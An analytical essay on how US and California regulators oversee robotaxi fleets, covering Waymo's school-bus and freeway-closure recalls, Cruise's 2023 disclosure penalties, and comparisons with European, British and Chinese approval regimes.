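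California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers, uses a measure that can help regulators notice a system-level failure before it hurts anyone. It counts a "stoppage event" when a car stands for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help, whether or not there was a crash. At the height of the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stoppage events in the affected area. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on under its own control, and crews retrieved the remaining cars.

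NHTSA can open a defect investigation on very little evidence. It began the school-bus investigation in October 2025 after a media report about one car in Atlanta. NHTSA reasoned in its *PE25013 Open Resume* that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so other cases had probably occurred. An investigation into one behaviour can extend to the process that produced it. For example, NHTSA asked Waymo for its test results and more than five years of design changes. In the Santa Monica case, NHTSA asked for causes and contributing factors, how Waymo first learned of the collision, and whether the car was within its ODD. The public rarely sees complete answers, because companies can ask the agency to keep business information confidential.

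Manufacturers start most recalls. Once a company decides that its product has a safety defect, it has five working days to notify NHTSA. The agency seldom needs to order a recall, and it must let the company contest the defect finding before it does. Lawmakers designed the procedure for private owners who take their cars to a dealer. In its letter about the June construction-zone recall, NHTSA said the software update would be provided "free of charge", although Waymo owns every car.

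In a recall filing, a company describes the defect but doesn't have to explain how its tests missed it. Waymo left the form's space for the cause empty in both its school-bus and construction-zone filings, although it described the mechanism of the school-bus defect under another heading.

The NTSB examines organisations most thoroughly. After the Tempe crash, it recommended that Uber finish introducing a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The NTSB has made Waymo and the school district formal parties to its Austin school-bus investigation, and it intends to issue recommendations, which could cover bus drivers and remote assistants as well as software. They will probably arrive at least a year after the events.

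### What Cruise told regulators

All of these tools depend on what the company discloses. On 3 October 2023, the day after a Cruise robotaxi hit and dragged a woman in San Francisco, Cruise staff who already knew about the dragging met officials from NHTSA, the California DMV and the city. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in its review for Cruise and General Motors, found that the staff had planned to rely on a video of the whole event to show what happened. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise showed journalists a version of the video that ended before the car moved off again.

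The law firm concluded that the staff had not set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. This is a lenient reading, and Cruise was paying the firm. But the staff played the full video, which they probably would not have done if they had planned to deceive regulators.

The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the complete footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later.

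| Date | Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | Two crash reports that left out the dragging |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false report to NHTSA |

The penalties total about $2.1 million, which is tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. The suspension hurt Cruise far more because it ended the service in Cruise's home city.

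All three penalties were for poor disclosure, not for designing a car that could pull forward with a person underneath it. NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to submit a plan for complying with the reporting order, file extra reports and meet the agency regularly for at least two years, but these requirements covered the company's reporting rather than its engineering.

NHTSA also opened a defect investigation in October 2023 into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It closed the investigation in January 2025, after Cruise's recall and a month after General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service. No driverless Cruise cars were left on the road, so the agency had little to gain from continuing. But other companies' cars also have to make sure nobody is underneath before they move, and a federal finding on how Cruise had tested for this would have helped those companies.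 The most detailed public account of Cruise's engineering is still the one Cruise and General Motors paid for.

### Repairs that come before the recall

Waymo can update its whole fleet without waiting for individual owners, so it has usually changed the cars in some way before it files a recall.

| Recall | Filed | State of the remedy at filing | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (25E084) | 10 December 2025 | Software fix complete since 17 November | Cars passed more buses; NHTSA opened a recall query |
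| Flooded roads (26E026) | 6 May 2026 | Interim limits on every car | A car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta |
| Construction zones (26E035) | 12 June 2026 | Freeway driving restricted; update finished on 29 June | Eleven entries into closed lanes from 1 October |
| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 19 November 2026 | Freeway service already suspended; final remedy in development | Still no final remedy at the end of November |
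| Officers' signals (26E087) | 19 November 2026 | Software fix complete since 6 November | No recurrence reported by the end of November |

Repairing the cars before the recall is better for passengers and pedestrians, but it means the recall gives NHTSA no chance to assess the fix before the cars use it. Waymo decides what the defect is, writes the fix, tests it and judges whether it is good enough. The agency can check the result only by watching for recurrences.

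Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, according to NHTSA's copy of the school-bus filing. That comparison helps to rank risks, but an offence common among human drivers can still be a defect in software, which the company can change in every car at once.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its earlier investigation and replaced it with a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. According to NHTSA's notice, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the notice, points out that the agency has not published the total number of incidents and stresses that a query is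 not a finding that the fix failed.

A majority of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it prevented most of them, because the cars probably drove much farther after the fix than before it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles at two million miles a week. If NHTSA counted incidents until it opened the query, the period after the fix includes roughly 35 school weeks, or 105 million miles at perhaps three million miles a week. About 85 per cent of the incidents would then fall in the later period if the fix had changed nothing, and 54 per cent if it had prevented four out of five.

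If the agency's count stopped at the end of January 2026, it would cover only about 20 million miles of driving in the school weeks after the fix, and a bare majority would mean that the fix had made almost no difference. These rough estimates ignore incidents from before the faulty release, but they show that outsiders need the dates and the total to judge the fix.

Waymo told Reuters that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times reported. The lack of citations is an imperfect measure of improvement, partly because schools were closed for much of the summer. Events can also go uncited. The first known event in Waymo's own filing led to no citation, and Waymo could find it in the car's data without an officer or camera being involved.

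The claim is still some evidence of progress. Waymo linked 12 citations to the original behaviour in seven weeks of autumn 2025. There were about 20 school weeks from April to early November 2026, so the same weekly rate would have produced about 34 citations, or about 50 if citations rose with the fleet's mileage. Unless enforcement became much weaker, the absence of citations suggests a real improvement, at least by the spring. Such an improvement is compatible with NHTSA's concern if most of the later incidents happened in the first months after the fix.

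Several causes can produce the same violation. In its recall, Waymo defined the defect as one mechanism, in which a stopped car classified itself as blocking another vehicle and drove on. Even if Waymo eliminated that mechanism, a car could still pass a bus after a wrong answer from remote assistance, as one did in January. NHTSA wants the query to identify what caused the incidents after the remedy, so it is the federal instrument most likely to reveal a weakness in how Waymo tests its fixes.

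The query came almost a year after the fix, and NHTSA had few ways to limit the risk in the meantime. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding. In November 2025, Topka asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo evidently kept operating during those hours, since one of its cars passed a bus in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January.

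### Two recalls for closed freeway lanes

Waymo issued the June recall because its cars had entered freeway construction zones thirteen times in April and May 2026. According to NHTSA's copy of the filing, the update made the cars better at recognising these zones, made them give the zones more weight, and improved their response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Press reports give later dates for the return, probably because they refer to when passengers could book freeway rides again. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives 29 July for Phoenix.

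Eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Tiền Phong reports that an interim remedy covered all 4,488 cars by 11 November. Recall 26E086 followed on 19 November.

Rivers writes that three cars entered the day before the Interstate 280 incident, which would be 5 November, while the filing lists three cars entering on 9 November. Either there were two groups of three or one account has the wrong date. If all three cars entered on the 5th, their entries would not show whether the limits Waymo introduced on the 6th worked.

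Entries fell only from 13 before the remedy to 11 after it, but the rate may have fallen further because the fleet had grown, and Waymo expanded its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Comparing rates requires the number of closures the cars met in each period, which Waymo hasn't published. Entries also come in clusters, because every car runs much the same software and may make the same mistake at the same closure. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, and if they all met the same closure, their entries should be counted as closer to one error than to seven.

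Still, the count is enough to show that the remedy did not solve the problem. Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began to install the update. It may have tested the new software extensively in simulation and with safety drivers before then, but its driverless fleet had spent almost no time on freeways with it.

Waymo filed the autumn events as a new defect, with a wider description that covers closed freeway lanes in general and both generations of its ADS. The June recall covered only construction zones and the fifth generation. The wider description makes sense if patrol cars closed some of the lanes, but it also means Waymo doesn't have to explain in the second recall why the first remedy was inadequate. NHTSA could ask for that explanation in a recall query, as it has for the school buses.

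The limits of 6 November were a different remedy from a software fix and may have failed for a different reason. A map is enough to keep cars off all freeways, but to keep them away from closed lanes while they still use freeways, somebody has to know where the closures are, and crews sometimes set those up at short notice.

### California's freeway order

The DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November. According to CBS News, the agency said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective measures that followed the May incidents. Freedom Bunker reports that the order applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, and has no end date. The public did not learn of the order until 17 November.

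The DMV's 2026 order to Waymo is an early use of rules, adopted on 28 April that year, that let the agency restrict part of a driverless service. The order removed Waymo's cars from the roads where the repeated failures had occurred but left them on surface streets, where they have the best crash record. The DMV had less precise options when it dealt with Cruise. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the agency asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Two months later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

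To return, Waymo has to show that it has corrected the problem. The DMV also wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. This requirement is broader than a recall, which covers only the defect described in the filing. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a final remedy.

The DMV hasn't published a pass mark. Suppose it wanted 95 per cent confidence that a car wrongly enters no more than one closure in 1,000. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 closures without wrongly entering one. Waymo can still test on California freeways with a trained driver behind the wheel. Fifty such cars, each meeting two closures a night, would reach 3,000 encounters in 30 nights. But if all 50 share the same ten closures on a given night, their 100 encounters are closer to ten independent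 tests, and testing would take about 300 nights. Waymo could also add variety in simulation or count encounters from other states.

The April rules also have police record violations in notices of noncompliance, ending what KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes as a long-standing exemption for driverless cars. The law behind these notices, Assembly Bill 1777, sets no fine, so a notice is more like a report to the regulator than a speeding ticket. Police can issue one without a crash, which partly fills the gap in the federal reporting order, but an officer has to see what happened.

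A company whose cars violate an emergency geofence may lose some or all of its permission to drive, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Before the state had allowed heavy driverless trucks to be tested, the DMV also prepared for a possible conflict between police instructions to leave a freeway and the trucks' limits. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that officials may have to direct these trucks away from their normal route.

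### Rules that begin before deployment

Under US federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and no federal agency approves an automated driving system (ADS) before it carries passengers. But California requires a permit, and the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* forbids deployment until the department has approved an application. The order also provides a separate application for changing the conditions in which the cars operate.

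Most other large car markets use some form of prior approval. Under type approval, used in the European Union and many other countries, an authority examines a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. Recent rules also require the authority to audit the manufacturer's safety management system.

| Rules | Permission needed | Safety management | Monitoring in service | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
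| US federal law | None for an ADS as such | No general requirement | Crash reports and defect investigations | No ADS-specific standard |
| UN Regulation No. 157, for automated lane-keeping | Type approval | The authority audits it | The manufacturer monitors incidents and reports critical ones | A request to the driver, then a minimal-risk manoeuvre |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | Type approval | The authority audits it | The manufacturer reports safety-critical events | The ADS must reach a minimal-risk condition |
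| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorisation for the vehicle and, if nobody aboard is in charge, a licence for the operator | Detailed rules to follow | The government must monitor performance; special inspectors examine incidents | Conditions set when the vehicle is authorised |
| China's national pilot programme, begun in 2023 | Approval for particular companies, models and areas | Required of participating companies | Companies monitor vehicles and report incidents | A minimal-risk strategy |

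The United Nations regulation applies only in countries that have adopted it and covers a Level 3 feature with a driver on board. UN negotiators have also drafted a worldwide regulation for automated driving systems in general, with a vote planned for June 2026. The drafts combine an audited safety management system with a safety case and monitoring on the road.

Britain's act is not yet fully in force. The government planned to complete the system in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot services earlier. The act's inspectors are to investigate incidents without assigning blame, as the NTSB does. The act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information, the kind of omission for which Cruise paid penalties, or to give false safety information.

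China regulates the services that support driverless cars more tightly than the United States does. Guidance from its transport ministry in 2023 calls for at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis, while Waymo has about one agent on duty for every 43 cars. In the earlier example of a 1,000-car fleet, a surge in requests needed 100 agents, and the Chinese ratio would provide more than 330. Nearly all of them would be idle on a normal day, so the ratio is an expensive way to prevent a queue. A company could also prevent one by taking cars off the road. Chinese manufacturers must also register over-the-air software updates with the authorities, who have warned them not to use updates to conceal defects.

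These systems involve a closer review of a company's process than an American recall does, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work. No European fleet approaches Waymo's size. An auditor checking in July 2025 whether Waymo had a procedure for testing new releases would probably have found one. To find the school-bus conflict, the auditor would have had to ask whether the procedure included running the new prediction software and the planner together beside a stopped bus.

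In Congress, a House draft of the SELF DRIVE Act from early 2026 would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. It would also let each manufacturer exempt up to 90,000 vehicles a year from existing standards, instead of 2,500, and would limit states' power to set their own requirements for ADS performance. If the Act defines those limits so broadly that states can no longer restrict a fleet because of how it drives, it would add a federal safety case requirement but remove the only power that took Waymo's cars off California's freeways.

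### Fast repairs or prior approval

A company can send a software fix to thousands of cars within days, but a slow approval process would delay it. Waymo installed the school-bus hotfix 18 days after deciding on it. If a regulator had first taken 60 days to review it, cars running the old software would have received about 14 more citations, at the rate of 12 in 50 days, for passing a school bus while children might have been crossing.

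Prior approval also gives less protection than it appears to. The DMV's permit system was in place when Waymo's cars drove into construction zones. The school-bus behaviour came from a release in August 2025, so even a perfect examination of the car that spring would have missed it. Aviation has much stricter approval than cars do, but American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX with flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The regulators had relied heavily on Boeing's own analysis, and any regulator of driverless cars would also have to rely on the developer's.

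Repairs after the fact come only once an incident has happened, and the people exposed to it are often pedestrians, road workers or schoolchildren who never agreed to the risk. The company also chooses how to describe the defect. If it describes the defect narrowly, the fix will be narrow too and won't address whatever allowed the defect through. Waymo's two freeway recalls, five months apart, are a reason to suspect a weakness in how it tests behaviour around closures, as well as in the software for recognising cones.

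Much of the disagreement goes away if the law treats changes that reduce exposure to risk differently from those that increase it. A company should be able to withdraw its cars from freeways, or make them wait longer at school buses, without approval. If the change is unnecessary, passengers lose some time. Restoring freeway service after a failure, or extending it to a new city, can wait for a regulator to examine the evidence, because a mistake could kill a road worker and the delay is only an inconvenience.

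The distinction isn't perfect, because a car that waits longer may block an ambulance or be hit from behind. The company should therefore still have to report such changes promptly. Slower expansion could also lead to more deaths if robotaxis are safer than the drivers they replace. But that objection is weak for freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles to show that robotaxis are safer.

Under this approach, someone outside Waymo would have had to approve its cars' return to the freeways in June. According to Waymo's filing, its own Field Safety Committee imposed the restriction in May, and the filing mentions no outside approval for ending it. A reviewer could have asked how many closures the new software had encountered, how many of those were distinct, and what the cars did at each. The DMV could also have required Waymo to start with a few dozen cars and report every encounter with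 a closure before the rest returned. There was time for this, since driverless freeway service ran for three months before the first of the autumn entries in October.
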